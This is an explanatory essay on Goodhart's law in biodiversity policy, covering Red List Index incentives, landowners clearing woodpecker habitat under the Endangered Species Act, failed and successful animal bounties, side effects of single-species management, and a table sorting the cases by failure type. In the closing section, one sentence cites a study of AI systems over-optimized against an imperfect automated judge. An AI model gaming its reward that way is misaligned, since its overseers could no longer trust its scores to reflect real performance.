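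The critics' evidence is about the Living Planet Index's data and arithmetic, not about people gaming it. Governments have little reason to game it, because it is only an optional indicator under the Kunming-Montreal framework. The Red List Index is a headline indicator in that framework (McRae, Cornford and colleagues, 2025, *The utility of the Living Planet Index as a policy tool*), so it is more exposed to pressure.

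### Could a target distort the Red List Index?

The Red List Index measures the average extinction risk of a group of species. Butchart, Akçakaya and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, explain that the usual version scores each species from 0 to 5: Least Concern is 0, Near Threatened 1, Vulnerable 2, Endangered 3, Critically Endangered 4 and Extinct 5. For N species,

index = 1 − (total score) / (5 × N)

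The index is 1 if every species is of Least Concern and 0 if all are extinct. Only genuine changes in a species' status affect the trend. If botanists find a new population of a rare orchid, they may move the species to a safer category, but they also correct its earlier category so that the discovery doesn't look like a recovery.

In *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss* (2011), Adrian Newton argued that making this index a target could distort both conservation and the assessments behind it. Suppose an agency responsible for 100 species helps ten Near Threatened species reach Least Concern, which removes ten points under the formula. Over the same period, four Critically Endangered species die out, which adds four points. The index still rises by 0.012.

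Scores based on the estimated probability of extinction would prevent this. In one set of such scores, Near Threatened is 0.0005, Critically Endangered 0.5 and Extinct 1, and the agency's index would fall by about 0.02. But an index with these scores mostly reflects species moving into or out of the Critically Endangered category. Butchart and colleagues report that most versions use equal steps between categories so that changes among less threatened species also affect the index.

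Assessors have to decide which changes are genuine, and that decision could distort the assessments. A government that wanted to show progress would benefit if assessors treated improvements as real and attributed declines to better data. Published numerical thresholds and documented evidence make this harder, as does using international specialist groups for most global assessments. Some national indices, however, rely on a country's own assessments.

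The index can also miss a decline even when nothing distorts it. Brummitt and colleagues note that many plants in the Least Concern category have lost habitat, but not enough to move them into a higher threat category.

Brummitt and colleagues also discuss Goodhart's law in relation to their own plant index. Assessing all of the nearly 380,000 known species was impractical, so for most major groups they drew a random sample of 1,500 species. In their main results, 816 of the assessed species were threatened. If conservationists concentrated on those species, the index would improve while unsampled plants continued to decline.

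They consider this unlikely to mislead anyone badly, because the sample is large and spans many groups and regions. They had also classified 59% of the threatened species using a criterion based on small or shrinking ranges and habitat. Improving the status of such a plant often means protecting its habitat, which also helps other species there. Those species benefit less if an agency protects the plant by other means, such as guarding individual specimens from collectors.

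Newton and Brummitt and colleagues predicted these distortions but did not observe them. Researchers could test for the distortion in the plant index by drawing a second random sample of species and keeping it out of the official figures. If the original species improved faster than those in the second sample, that would suggest conservationists were favouring species in the index.

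## Why have species protection rules and bounties backfired?

Saving a species takes more than scoring its risk of extinction. Governments also have to change what people do, usually by forbidding them to harm a rare animal or, if the animal is a pest, by paying them to kill it. Some of these rules and bounties have given people a reason to do the opposite of what the government wanted.

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an endangered animal, which includes shooting, trapping or harming it. From 1975 until September 2026, federal regulations counted damage to habitat as harm if it killed or injured the animals. But the habitat rule applied only where a protected animal lived. A landowner could legally cut down a forest that suited a protected bird if the bird hadn't yet arrived.

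### The landowner's choice

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the pine forests of the southeastern United States and usually nests in trees more than 70 years old. Under federal guidelines from 1985, private landowners had to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony (a breeding pair, their young and a few helpers). *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) cites estimates that housing one colony cost a landowner $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber.

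In their model, an owner who wants the most money from the land should cut early if

g × d × (B − A) > C

where g is the chance that woodpeckers settle on the land, d is the chance that the government then finds them, B is the value of harvesting the trees later, A is what the land can still earn under restrictions (from raking pine straw, for example), and C is the cost of felling the trees before their best age.

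Suppose B is $120,000, A is $20,000 and C is $5,000. Cutting early then pays if g, the chance of being restricted, exceeds 5%. Because g is highest near existing colonies, the incentive to clear is strongest on the land woodpeckers are most likely to reach.

The best-known example is Ben Cone, a North Carolina landowner. In 1991 he and a colleague counted 29 woodpeckers in 12 colonies on his land, and federal rules barred him from logging within half a mile of each colony, according to the North Carolina History Project's *Ben Cone, Jr., and the Endangered Species Act*. To keep the birds from spreading, he began felling his pines when the trees were 40 years old instead of 80.

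### Early logging in North Carolina

Lueck and Michael used Forest Service surveys of 1,199 privately owned plots in North Carolina to find out whether other owners behaved like Cone. Surveyors visited each plot in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90, and owners harvested 32% of the plots between the two visits. The economists counted the known woodpecker colonies around each plot and estimated how the chance of harvest changed with the number of colonies, after allowing for the trees' age, species and value, site quality and the type of owner.

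| Age of the trees | Chance of harvest with no colonies within 15 miles | Chance of harvest with 171 colonies within 15 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 27.8% | 33.8% |
| 50 years | 44.1% | 50.9% |
| 70 years | 61.5% | 67.8% |

Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also harvested their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger, on average, than owners in areas with few. Lueck and Michael think it more likely that a few owners harvested much earlier than that every owner harvested slightly earlier. If a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years instead of 70, the average harvest age would fall by three years.

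"Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act" (Lueck and Michael, 2003) estimates that North Carolina landowners felled an extra 5,090 to 15,144 acres of pine to avoid the law's restrictions on red-cockaded woodpecker habitat. Under ideal conditions, that land could have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. The loss is large compared with the 84 colonies on private land in the Sandhills, the state's main woodpecker region, in the early 1980s.

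The low end of the range comes from counting colonies within five miles, and that count had no statistically significant effect on logging. The economists suggest that some of the nearest plots were already under restrictions, so their owners couldn't cut. The comparison also depends heavily on the Sandhills, where most of the woodpeckers were. If owners there had some other reason to cut early, the estimate would overstate the law's effect.

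Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, reached a similar conclusion using whether owners knew or believed that woodpeckers lived nearby. Those who thought there was a colony within a mile were about 25% more likely to cut their trees, and they tended to clear-cut. Owners' beliefs are a better indicator of motive than a count of colonies, since owners can't react to birds they don't know about.

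The studies leave some doubt about which owners respond to the risk of regulation. An earlier analysis, *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael 1998), found that timber companies did but other private owners did not. Cone belonged to the second group, so his case may be less typical than its fame suggests.

### Early building near Tucson

The cactus ferruginous pygmy-owl, a small desert owl, gained protection under the Endangered Species Act in Arizona in 1997. The government then proposed a map of its critical habitat that included land around the fast-growing city of Tucson. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006), John List, Michael Margolis and Daniel Osgood compared development on the mapped land with development on other land in the area.

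Building on the owl's habitat sped up after each of several events likely to alarm owners. The economists' preferred estimate is that owners developed this land about a year sooner than they would have otherwise. Habitat parcels also lost value when the government published the map, which is consistent with owners expecting restrictions.

Building a year earlier may matter little to an owl if the houses would have been built anyway, but it matters more if the government would have protected the land during that year.

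### Does the Act do more harm than good?

Evidence of early clearing doesn't show that the Act is bad for endangered species overall. The Act also stopped owners from felling trees that woodpeckers already used, and Lueck and Michael could not estimate how much habitat this saved. They therefore don't know whether the Act increased or reduced the woodpeckers' habitat on private land.

In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Noah Greenwald and colleagues estimated that the law had prevented about 291 extinctions since 1973. Only four species had definitely died out after receiving protection, and another 22 possibly had. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many listed species would have died out without the law, and Greenwald works for the Center for Biological Diversity, which sues to enforce it. But even if the true number is much lower, only a great deal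 of early logging would outweigh it.

In *The effectiveness of the US endangered species act*, Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina (2007) compared listed species more directly with similar unlisted ones. Listing helped species that also received substantial government money, but listed species without that money tended to do worse than their matches. Early clearing could help explain this, though the study didn't measure what landowners did.

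Lueck and Michael caution that owners may not treat every species this way. Early clearing is less likely if people know little about where a species lives, or if its habitat is widely scattered or hard to destroy. It also depends on who owns the land, since public foresters don't lose personal income when a protected species arrives. In a follow-up paper, Lueck and Michael (2004) found that the Act reduced logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, home of the northern spotted owl.

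About four fifths of the woodpecker's colonies were on public land in 1995, which helps explain how the species could recover despite the logging in North Carolina. In 2024 the government moved it from "endangered" to the less serious category of "threatened".

### Safe harbor agreements

In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which enforces the Act on land, began offering a "safe harbor" to landowners with woodpeckers. The owner agrees to look after the existing colonies, and in return the government promises no further restrictions if more birds arrive. In the formula above, new birds no longer reduce the value of the land from B to A, so the owner has nothing to gain by cutting the trees early.

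The timber company International Paper got an agreement that went further. It made extra woodpeckers an asset by letting the company "bank" any that bred on its land and use them to meet its obligations elsewhere.

Lueck and Michael's follow-up found little evidence of early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s, unlike in the 1980s. Safe harbor agreements probably explain only part of the change, because the first ones came in the mid-1990s and the Fish and Wildlife Service had already drafted rules in 1992 that halved the acreage owners had to protect for each colony.

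The problem persisted in 2006, when officials told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, that they were mapping woodpecker habitat there. Residents responded by cutting down mature pines, according to *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. A safe harbor agreement reassures owners who sign one, but someone with a single building plot may find it quicker to cut down the trees.

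### Does destroying habitat still count as harm?

On 14 September 2026, the US federal government stopped treating habitat destruction as a way of taking an endangered animal. The Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service withdrew their definition of "harm" in a rule published that July, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm”* (Federal Register, 2026). They now hold that taking requires a deliberate act against a particular animal.

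NPR's *Trump administration rolls back a key protection for imperiled wildlife* (2026) reported in July that the rollback would allow logging and drilling in important habitat as long as nobody killed or injured the animals themselves. In September, the director of the Fish and Wildlife Service went further, telling staff that there is no take if nobody intends to harm the animal, however serious the injury, according to Fortozo's *DOJ defends rule rescinding 'harm' definition* (2026).

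Some habitat protections remain. Federal agencies still may not carry out, fund or authorise projects that are likely to destroy critical habitat. States can keep stricter laws, and existing permits and agreements stay in effect.

The agencies based the change on their reading of the law's text, not on evidence about early clearing. The change still removes the reason to clear early, since an owner can now wait and cut the trees even after the woodpeckers arrive. But it also removes the reason to spare those trees, and with it most of the reason to sign a safe harbor agreement. Opponents raised the point about safe harbor agreements during the consultation. The agencies accepted that owners would no longer need permits to alter habitat, but said they had no legal power to require them.

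Environmental groups and 21 attorneys general have sued to overturn the change, and a bipartisan group of former agency directors has condemned it, as Price (2026) reports in *Pushback Mounts Against Trump’s Attacks on the Endangered Species Act*. On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases in the government's favour without a trial. The judges had not ruled by mid-October.

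An owner who expects a court or a later president to restore the old definition has a reason to clear land now. Similarly, North Carolina landowners rushed to drain wetlands in 1999, when the state proposed stricter limits on draining them. According to Lueck and Michael, within a few months they had drained 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they normally did in a year.

### Rat tails in Hanoi and cobras in Delhi

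A bounty uses the number of animals killed as a proxy for a smaller population. In *Of Rats, Rice, and Race*, the historian Michael Vann (2003) used French colonial archives to reconstruct a well-known failure in Hanoi. The French had built sewers under their quarter of the city, and rats thrived in them. In 1902, fearing plague, officials hired Vietnamese workers to hunt the rats underground. The hunters reported killing thousands a day, and more than 20,000 on one day in June, but the rats kept coming.

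Officials then offered the public one cent per rat. They asked for only the tail, which spared them disposing of the bodies. Soon they noticed live rats without tails in the city. People were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go, presumably to breed. Others smuggled rats in from outside Hanoi, and inspectors found people farming them on the outskirts. The government ended the bounty.

This is a clear case of adversarial failure, in which people exploit a proxy to collect its reward. The archives establish that the fraud happened but don't show how many of the tails came from it, or whether Hanoi ended up with more rats than it would have had without a bounty.

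The story of Delhi's cobra bounty is more famous but has much weaker support. In the usual version, British officials offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the officials cancelled the reward, the breeders released their snakes, leaving the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert popularised the tale in his 2001 book *Der Kobra-Effekt*, and economists now call this kind of failure the "cobra effect".

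The colonial government paid for dead snakes in parts of India in the nineteenth century. But the story that people in Delhi bred snakes for the bounty is usually told without a date, a named official or a reference to any document from the time. It may have grown out of a real suspicion that somebody was breeding snakes. Without better evidence, it is best treated as a parable.

### Wild pigs at Fort Benning

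The US Army had more control over its bounty at Fort Benning, a base in Georgia with a large population of wild pigs. In 2007 it began paying hunters $40 for each pig's tail. In *Effectiveness of a bounty program for reducing wild pig densities*, Stephen Ditchkoff and colleagues (2017) found that the estimated population grew even though hunters collected bounties on more than 1,100 pigs.

People reportedly bought tails from meat processors and sold them to the Army at a profit, but the researchers put more weight on what honest hunters did. Hunters put out food to attract pigs, and the better-fed sows had more young, and more of the young survived. Many hunters also preferred to shoot large males as trophies, which does little to slow a pig population because the remaining males can mate with all the sows.

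The bounty could therefore have failed even if the Army had checked every tail perfectly. Pigs breed so fast that hunters generally have to remove well over half of a population each year just to stop it growing. The study can't rule out that the pigs would have increased even faster without the bounty, but the Army was paying to reduce the population, and it grew instead.

### Bounties that seem to have worked

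Louisiana also pays for tails, with better results. Nutria, large South American rodents, eat the roots of marsh plants and turn coastal marsh into open water. Since 2002 the state has paid licensed hunters and trappers for each nutria tail, $4 at first and $6 in recent years. In many seasons they have handed in hundreds of thousands of tails. Aerial surveys suggest that the area of damaged marsh fell from more than 80,000 acres in 2003 to less than 10,000 in 2010.

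Hurricanes and changes in water levels also affect the marsh, so the bounty may not explain the whole improvement. But the state judges the programme by the condition of the marsh, which hunters can't improve just by handing in extra tails.

Participants have to register, show that they have a landowner's permission, and report where they killed the animals. The state also rejects tails shorter than seven inches, so nobody can cut one in two and claim twice. A determined breeder could get around these checks, but raising a nutria would probably cost more than the $6 reward, because the animal takes months to grow and eats a great deal. Rats in Hanoi were cheaper to raise because they grew quickly and could live on scraps.

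On the Columbia and Snake rivers in the Pacific Northwest, a bounty programme pays anglers $6 to $10 for each large northern pikeminnow, a native fish that eats young salmon. The most successful anglers have made more than $100,000 in a season, so there is a strong incentive to cheat. To make cheating harder, the programme requires anglers to register before they fish and to bring in the whole fish the same day. Farming pikeminnow for the bounty would make little money because the fish take years to reach the minimum length of nine inches.

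The programme's managers aim to remove 10–20% of the larger pikeminnow each year rather than eliminate the species, because the larger fish eat the most salmon. They estimate that these removals have cut the number of young salmon lost to pikeminnow by up to 40%. The figure comes from models, however, and other predators may eat some of the salmon saved. It is harder to show that more adult salmon return from the sea.

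When Britain set out in 1981 to eradicate nutria, known there as coypu, from eastern England, it paid trappers a salary instead of a bounty for each animal. It also promised them a bonus of up to three years' pay if they wiped out the coypu within ten years, and the bonus shrank the longer they took. A bounty would have given trappers a reason to leave some coypu alive, and with a salary alone they would have lost their jobs by succeeding. The government declared the coypu gone in 1989.

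## What happens to an ecosystem managed for one species?

Even a rule or bounty that works as intended affects species it doesn't target. Every animal eats some species, is food for others and competes with others, so changing the numbers or habitat of one species changes those of the species it interacts with.

### Why managers choose one species

The law is one reason ecosystems are managed for single species. The US Endangered Species Act is meant to conserve the ecosystems that endangered species depend on, but the government lists species one at a time, and federal agencies may not jeopardise any species on the list. A judge can decide whether a dam threatens a particular fish more easily than whether a river is healthy. Donors also give more readily to save pandas than soil fungi, and pandas are easier to count.

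Conservationists often add that the chosen animal is an umbrella species, meaning that protecting it also protects many others, usually because it needs a lot of habitat. Binbin Li and Stuart Pimm (2016) found that the giant panda's range overlaps with those of 70% of the forest birds, 70% of the forest mammals and 31% of the forest amphibians that live only in mainland China. But overlap doesn't guarantee protection. Sheng Li and colleagues (2020) found that leopards had disappeared from 81% of the reserves in the panda's range and dholes, a kind of wild dog, from 95%.

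Megan Branton and John Richardson (2011) pooled 15 studies and found that places with an umbrella species tended to have more species than places without one. This may only mean that good habitat suits many animals. An umbrella species is least reliable when managers alter a place to suit it instead of just protecting the place. In Wyoming, land managers mowed sagebrush to improve it for the greater sage-grouse, a common choice of umbrella species. Jason Carlisle and colleagues (2018) found that two songbirds that depend on sagebrush stopped nesting in the mowed patches.

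### How effects spread

If managers remove a predator, its prey may multiply and strip the vegetation, which ecologists call a trophic cascade. Adding a competitor may leave other species without enough food. Two protected species can need different conditions in the same marsh, or one can eat the other, as sea otters eat abalone.

A less obvious route is apparent competition, in which one prey species harms another by feeding their shared predator. In an invented example, a herd of 200 caribou would grow by 20 animals a year without wolves. Ten wolves nearby eat mainly moose, but each also kills one caribou a year, so the herd grows by 10. Loggers then clear old forest, shrubs grow back, and the moose and wolf populations triple. The wolves now kill 30 caribou a year, and the herd shrinks by 10. The wolves don't starve as caribou become scarce, because they still have moose.

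When a single-species programme does damage, the fault may be poor knowledge of the ecosystem or the wrong target. If managers would have acted differently had they foreseen the damage, more research might have prevented it. If they would have gone ahead because the damage didn't count against their target, a better model of the ecosystem wouldn't have helped.

### Water gates for a sparrow

The Cape Sable seaside sparrow lives only in the marshes of southern Florida and nests just above the ground. From 1993, managed water flows flooded nearly half of its range for several breeding seasons and rapidly changed the vegetation it nests in, according to *Water levels, rapid vegetational changes, and the endangered Cape Sable seaside-sparrow* (Nott, Bass and colleagues, 1998). The western subpopulation fell from about 2,600 birds in 1992 to about 400 in 1993.

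In 1999 the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the way the Army Corps of Engineers ran the water system jeopardised the Cape Sable seaside sparrow. The Corps began closing gates upstream of the western marshes for months each year to keep the nesting ground dry for at least 60 consecutive days in the breeding season, long enough for a pair to raise a brood. Audubon Florida's *Cape Sable Seaside Sparrow* explains that the closures hold water back in Water Conservation Area 3A, a large marsh to the north, where high water harms Miccosukee tribal lands and cuts off culturally important tree islands.

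That marsh was also a main nesting area for the snail kite, an endangered hawk that feeds almost entirely on apple snails. The snails lay their eggs on plant stems above the water, and deep water kills the plants if it lasts too long. Florida's kites fell from more than 3,000 in 1999 to about 700 a decade later. Drought also hurt the kites, so the gates can't have caused the whole decline. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2006) concluded that the plan would not jeopardise the sparrow, the kite or the wood stork. The Miccosukee Tribe challenged that conclusion in court.

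The western sparrows never came close to recovering, because rain and water from other directions still reach their habitat. The kites rebounded, but largely because a bigger, invasive apple snail spread through other Florida wetlands. The statewide kite count therefore doesn't show whether the marsh behind the gates has recovered.

Managers knew that closing the gates would hold water upstream, even if they couldn't predict how many kites would be lost. Most of the damage therefore came from the target, which measured dry days in one bird's habitat and did not include the neighboring marsh. Canals and levees make the conflict worse by leaving the water few other routes south.

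The dispute has continued for more than two decades. In *Species Management*, the South Florida Water Management District complained that a 2016 federal opinion would "virtually decommission" the gates and that nobody knew how this would affect the marsh. In early 2024, after heavy winter rain, the Corps got permission to keep the gates open for 90 days, South Central Florida Life reported. In *Draft Recommendations on Water Flows and Habitat*, a team from federal and state agencies and the Miccosukee Tribe has since proposed relaxing the closures whenever water in the upstream marsh is too high. According to Inside Climate News' *Mounting Habitat Pressures Prompt New Conservation Program for Ailing Florida Bird*, a programme launched in 2025 is meant to give managers ways to help the sparrow besides operating the gates.

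### Cats and rabbits on Macquarie Island

In the nineteenth century, sealers brought cats and rabbits to Macquarie Island, an Australian island halfway to Antarctica. In 1978 managers released the myxoma virus, which kills rabbits, and the rabbit population fell from well over 100,000 to fewer than 20,000. The cats then ate more of the island's burrowing seabirds, so managers began eradicating the cats in 1985, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. They killed the last cat in 2000.

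Removing the cats rid the seabirds of a major predator. But the rabbits multiplied, and in just over six years they had turned large areas of tall vegetation into short lawn or bare ground. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, attributed this to the loss of the cats, because the rabbits had increased even though managers were still using the virus, and estimated that further conservation work would cost more than AU$24 million.

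Other biologists replied that the study had not established a causal link to the cats alone. They argued that changes in the managers' almost yearly releases of the virus had helped the rabbits recover. The island's history partly supports them, because rabbits and cats were both abundant in the 1970s. But cats may have mattered more once the virus had made rabbits scarce, since a few hundred predators can hold down a small population more easily than a large one. Both explanations could be true, and comparing one island before and after can't separate them.

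The managers wanted healthy seabirds and vegetation and would have welcomed a warning that the virus might not be enough. They failed mainly because they lacked knowledge, though Bergstrom and colleagues argued that the outcome was predictable from the rabbits' history.

To remedy this, teams eradicated the island's remaining pests (rabbits, rats and mice) together between 2010 and 2014. They used poison bait, another rabbit virus, and hunters with dogs. The bait also killed more than 2,000 birds, including giant petrels and skuas. Since then, tussock grass and other large plants have regrown and several burrowing seabirds have increased. Skuas, which had been eating rabbits, have declined.

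### Wolves and caribou

Apparent competition is the standard explanation for the decline of woodland caribou in western Canada. As in the invented example, logging has led to more moose and wolves, and roads and pipeline corridors help the wolves reach caribou. British Columbia responds by shooting wolves from helicopters until there are fewer than three per 1,000 square kilometres, a threshold from the Government of British Columbia's *Caribou Recovery Program* (2026). That usually means killing 70–90% of the wolves in an area and repeating the cull every year or two because the wolves soon return.

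A 2019 study of 18 herds concluded that killing wolves and penning pregnant caribou were the most effective treatments. Critics reanalysed the data and found that a model with no treatment effect fitted about as well, and that the type of caribou predicted a herd's trend better than the treatment did. They objected that the culls were mostly done on the range of one type of mountain caribou, while half of the untreated herds belonged to another type, which lives in deep snow and loses few animals to wolves.

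In *Effectiveness of population-based recovery actions for threatened southern mountain caribou*, Lamb, Williams and colleagues (2024) responded with 51 years of data on 40 herds. Killing wolves, with no other treatment, raised a herd's annual growth rate by about 8 percentage points (90% interval 2–13). The result was similar when the researchers compared treated herds with untreated herds of the same type. This answers much of the criticism, although several of them work for the governments that run the culls.

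They estimated that with all the recovery measures, which included killing 1,986 wolves, there were 1,548 more caribou in 2023 than in a simulation without them, a difference of 52%. The actual population fell by 51% between 1991 and 2023, from 9,639 to 4,727. The B.C. Ministry of Water, Land and Resource Stewardship's *Predator Reduction to Support Caribou Recovery* (2025) omits the comparison with the simulation when it reports that the populations "have increased by 52%" since the culls began.

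The benefit of culling wolves also varies by place. Gharajehdaghipour, Auger‐Méthé and Burton (2025, *Neonate mortality in mountain caribou*) tracked one herd across two calving areas before and after a cull. More calves survived in the steep area after the cull, but it made no difference in the flatter one, according to UBC's *Wolf reduction boosts caribou survival*.

Opponents also point to the cost, as in *BC Just Spent $74,900 to Kill a Single Wolf in the Kootenays* (Cox, 2026). The average in the winter of 2024–25 was about $4,000 per wolf. But cost per wolf is a poor measure of this programme, because a crew that searches for weeks and finds one wolf may be in a place that already meets the density target. Rewarding crews for a low cost per wolf would send them where wolves are common instead of where caribou need help.

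A stronger objection to the cull is that the ministry itself names landscape disturbance, mainly from forestry, as the ultimate cause of the decline. Yet 2,398 hectares of logging are approved or pending in the habitat of one herd where the province kills wolves, according to *BC seeks another five years of wolf killing* (2026) by Raincoast, a conservation group that opposes the cull. Raincoast argued in *Letter in Science states that Canada's wolf cull subsidizes industry* (2024) that wolf control allows governments to keep approving such logging.

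The province replies that it is also protecting habitat, including 203,000 hectares added to one park in 2024. The B.C. Caribou Recovery Program's *Proposed Continuation of Predator Reduction to Support Caribou Recovery* (2026) reports that 14 of the 15 treated herds are stable or growing and proposes another five years of culls. Habitat will take decades to recover, and without culls many herds would probably die out before then. Clayton Lamb, who led the 2024 study, told Global News, "It's not the wolves' fault", but said caribou would disappear if people stopped shooting wolves.

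Biologists understand this system fairly well, so the main weakness is the target. Caribou numbers can rise every year the cull continues, whether or not the forest is recovering. A better test is whether a herd could sustain itself without the cull. In the winter of 2023–24, poor weather meant that crews killed no wolves in the Chinchaga herd's range, which made that winter a small version of the test. Fewer calves survived, and wolves killed three collared females, the first such deaths the province had confirmed since culling began there.

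Nobody has properly measured how the wolf culls affect the rest of the ecosystem. Raincoast warns that coyotes and cougars may increase and that disease may spread differently among deer and moose. The ministry says wolf numbers in culled areas recover 30–100% by the following winter.

### Hatchery salmon

Hatcheries around the North Pacific release about five billion young salmon a year. Alaska expanded its hatcheries in the 1970s, when wild runs were poor, to give fishers more to catch. Hatcheries in Prince William Sound now release hundreds of millions of young pink salmon a year, and tens of millions of adults can return. The programme has worked as measured by the number of fish caught.

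But the released fish feed in the same ocean as wild ones. *Evaluating signals of oil spill impacts, climate, and species interactions* found that every sockeye salmon stock it examined in the region became less productive as returns of hatchery pink salmon rose, especially above 30 million. The data couldn't show whether the pinks were eating young sockeye or competing with them for food. *Recent declines in salmon body size impact ecosystems and fisheries* linked abundant pink salmon to smaller sockeye, though climate also affected their size. Smaller females lay fewer eggs. Some hatchery fish also stray into rivers and breed with wild salmon, which can make the wild population less fit.

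The evidence on seabirds comes from a natural experiment. Pink salmon live for two years, and in much of the North Pacific they are far more numerous in odd-numbered years. Alan Springer and Gus van Vliet (2014) found that kittiwakes and tufted puffins in the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands bred less successfully in those years. Climate is an unlikely explanation, since it doesn't alternate between odd and even years.

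Hatcheries are responsible for only part of the pink salmon's effect on the birds. Greg Ruggerone and James Irvine (2018) estimated that about 15% of adult pink salmon between 1990 and 2015 came from hatcheries, so wild pinks would still affect them if every hatchery closed. Defenders add that hatcheries support fishing towns and that Alaska's wild pink salmon have remained abundant.

In the 1970s, hatchery planners had little reason to think the ocean might run short of salmon food, so the original problem was partly ignorance. The larger problem now is the target, because an operator who earns money from pink salmon doesn't bear the losses when the sockeye catch shrinks or puffin chicks starve.

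### Shooting one owl to save another

The northern spotted owl of the Pacific Northwest may be the best-known umbrella species in the United States. In 1994 the federal government sharply restricted logging in old forests, largely because of the owl, and the restrictions also protected habitat for salamanders, salmon and the marbled murrelet, a seabird. The owl still kept declining, partly because of past logging and partly because of the barred owl, a larger relative that spread west from eastern North America during the twentieth century. The barred owl eats a wider range of prey, lives at higher densities and drives spotted owls from their territories.

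David Wiens and colleagues (2021) tested whether killing barred owls would help spotted owls. In five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California, crews removed 2,485 barred owls from some forests and left other forests alone for comparison. Spotted owl populations then declined by 0.2% a year in the forests with removals and by 12.1% a year in the others. This is stronger evidence than exists for most wildlife culls, but it shows that the removals nearly stopped the decline, not that spotted owls recovered.

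In August 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service approved a plan to shoot up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Animal welfare groups sued, arguing that the killing would be cruel, expensive and endless, since barred owls would keep moving back in. Some opponents also regard the barred owl's spread as natural. In October 2025 the US Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution that would have blocked the plan.

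Supporters acknowledge the harm to barred owls but argue that people probably helped the species cross the Great Plains by planting trees and suppressing fires, and that it remains common across the continent, while the northern spotted owl has nowhere else to live. The plan would leave barred owls in most of their range. Barred owls also threaten smaller western animals that did not evolve alongside them, including screech owls and salamanders, so removing them may help those species too. If the spotted owl died out, the old forests would lose one of their strongest legal protections, even though other species would still need those forests.

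## Which kind of Goodhart failure was each case?

The pig bounty at Fort Benning could have failed even if every hunter had been honest, while Hanoi's rat bounty attracted fraud. Stricter inspection might have helped in Hanoi but not at Fort Benning. To choose a remedy, a manager needs to know which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms is causing the failure. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests testing their scheme by collecting real examples and trying to sort them.

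### What each failure looks like

In a **regressional failure**, the chosen sites turn out worse than their scores even though nobody cheats and nothing changes on the ground. An agency can check for it by surveying the chosen sites again. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the online post in which Garrabrant introduced the four types, recommends a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. The agency can then choose sites with one measure and estimate their true value with the other.

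In **extremal failure**, the goal improves with the proxy through the ordinary range, then levels off or gets worse at high values. Hatchery salmon come close, since the harm to sockeye was clearest when more than 30 million hatchery pinks returned. But measurement error can produce the same pattern. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that if very large errors are sufficiently more common than very large true values, the highest scores tend to go with lower true values. An investigator therefore also needs evidence that the system works differently at the extreme, such as signs that the ocean is running short of food.

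**Causal failure** becomes visible when somebody changes the proxy and the goal doesn't change. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the problem disappears if people only look for places where the proxy is already high. A river that otters chose is probably clean, but a river that somebody stocked with otters may not be. Results alone may not distinguish causal failure from regressional failure, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems optimized against an imperfect automated judge, notes that the two would look much alike in its experiments. The best evidence is a controlled intervention. Shooting barred owls passed such a test, because spotted owls nearly stopped declining only in the forests where crews did it.

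**Adversarial failure** is visible when people change their behaviour after a reward or penalty is announced. Near Tucson, for example, building sped up after news that alarmed landowners. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish "cobra effects", in which an incentive gives people a new motive, from cases in which people already had conflicting aims. In those cases, people may not visibly change what they do.

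A shift in the overall pattern doesn't prove that anyone changed their behaviour. Braganza describes how competition can spread practices that score well even if nobody adopts them on purpose. If donors pay by the tree, charities that already plant cheap, fast-growing species may win more grants and expand.

### Sorting the cases

The last column of the table rates the evidence for the mechanism, which is often weaker than the evidence that the metric misled people.

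| Proxy | Intended goal | Main mechanism | Who or what did the optimizing | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hectares planted under Chile's subsidy | A real gain in forest | Causal, partly adversarial | Landowners | Moderate: simulations based on satellite maps |
| Total forest area | Natural forest that persists | None of the four | Governments and timber companies | Strong that the total hides losses, weak on intent |
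| Mapped potential for more trees | Restored ecosystems | Regressional and extremal | Planners choosing sites | Moderate: the map ignored fire, but its effect is uncertain |
| Carbon above a regional average | Additional carbon in forests | Regressional, made worse by developers | The crediting formula and developers | Strong for the error, moderate for developers' search |
| Percentage of land or sea protected | Less loss of nature | None on land, possibly adversarial at sea | Governments | Moderate on land, weak at sea |
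| Habitat "saved" by averted-loss offsets | No net loss | Adversarial | Developers | Moderate: many offsets added little, but motives are unclear |
| National wetland acreage | Working wetlands | None of the four | Nobody in particular | Strong: ponds produced the only net gain |
| Living Planet Index | Healthy wildlife populations | None of the four | Nobody | Moderate: researchers dispute the arithmetic |
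| Red List Index | Fewer extinctions | Adversarial | Agencies and assessors | None yet: only a prediction |
| Occupied woodpecker habitat | More woodpeckers | Adversarial | Private landowners | Moderate: several studies, but they disagree on which owners respond |
| Rat tails in Hanoi | Fewer rats | Adversarial | Residents | Strong for the fraud, weak for its effect on rat numbers |
| Pig tails at Fort Benning | Fewer pigs | Causal | Hunters | Moderate: no comparison without a bounty |
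| Catch of hatchery pink salmon | Productive fisheries | Extremal | Hatchery operators | Moderate: mostly correlations |
| Caribou numbers | Herds that can sustain themselves | Causal | British Columbia's government | Moderate: one herd's winter without a cull |
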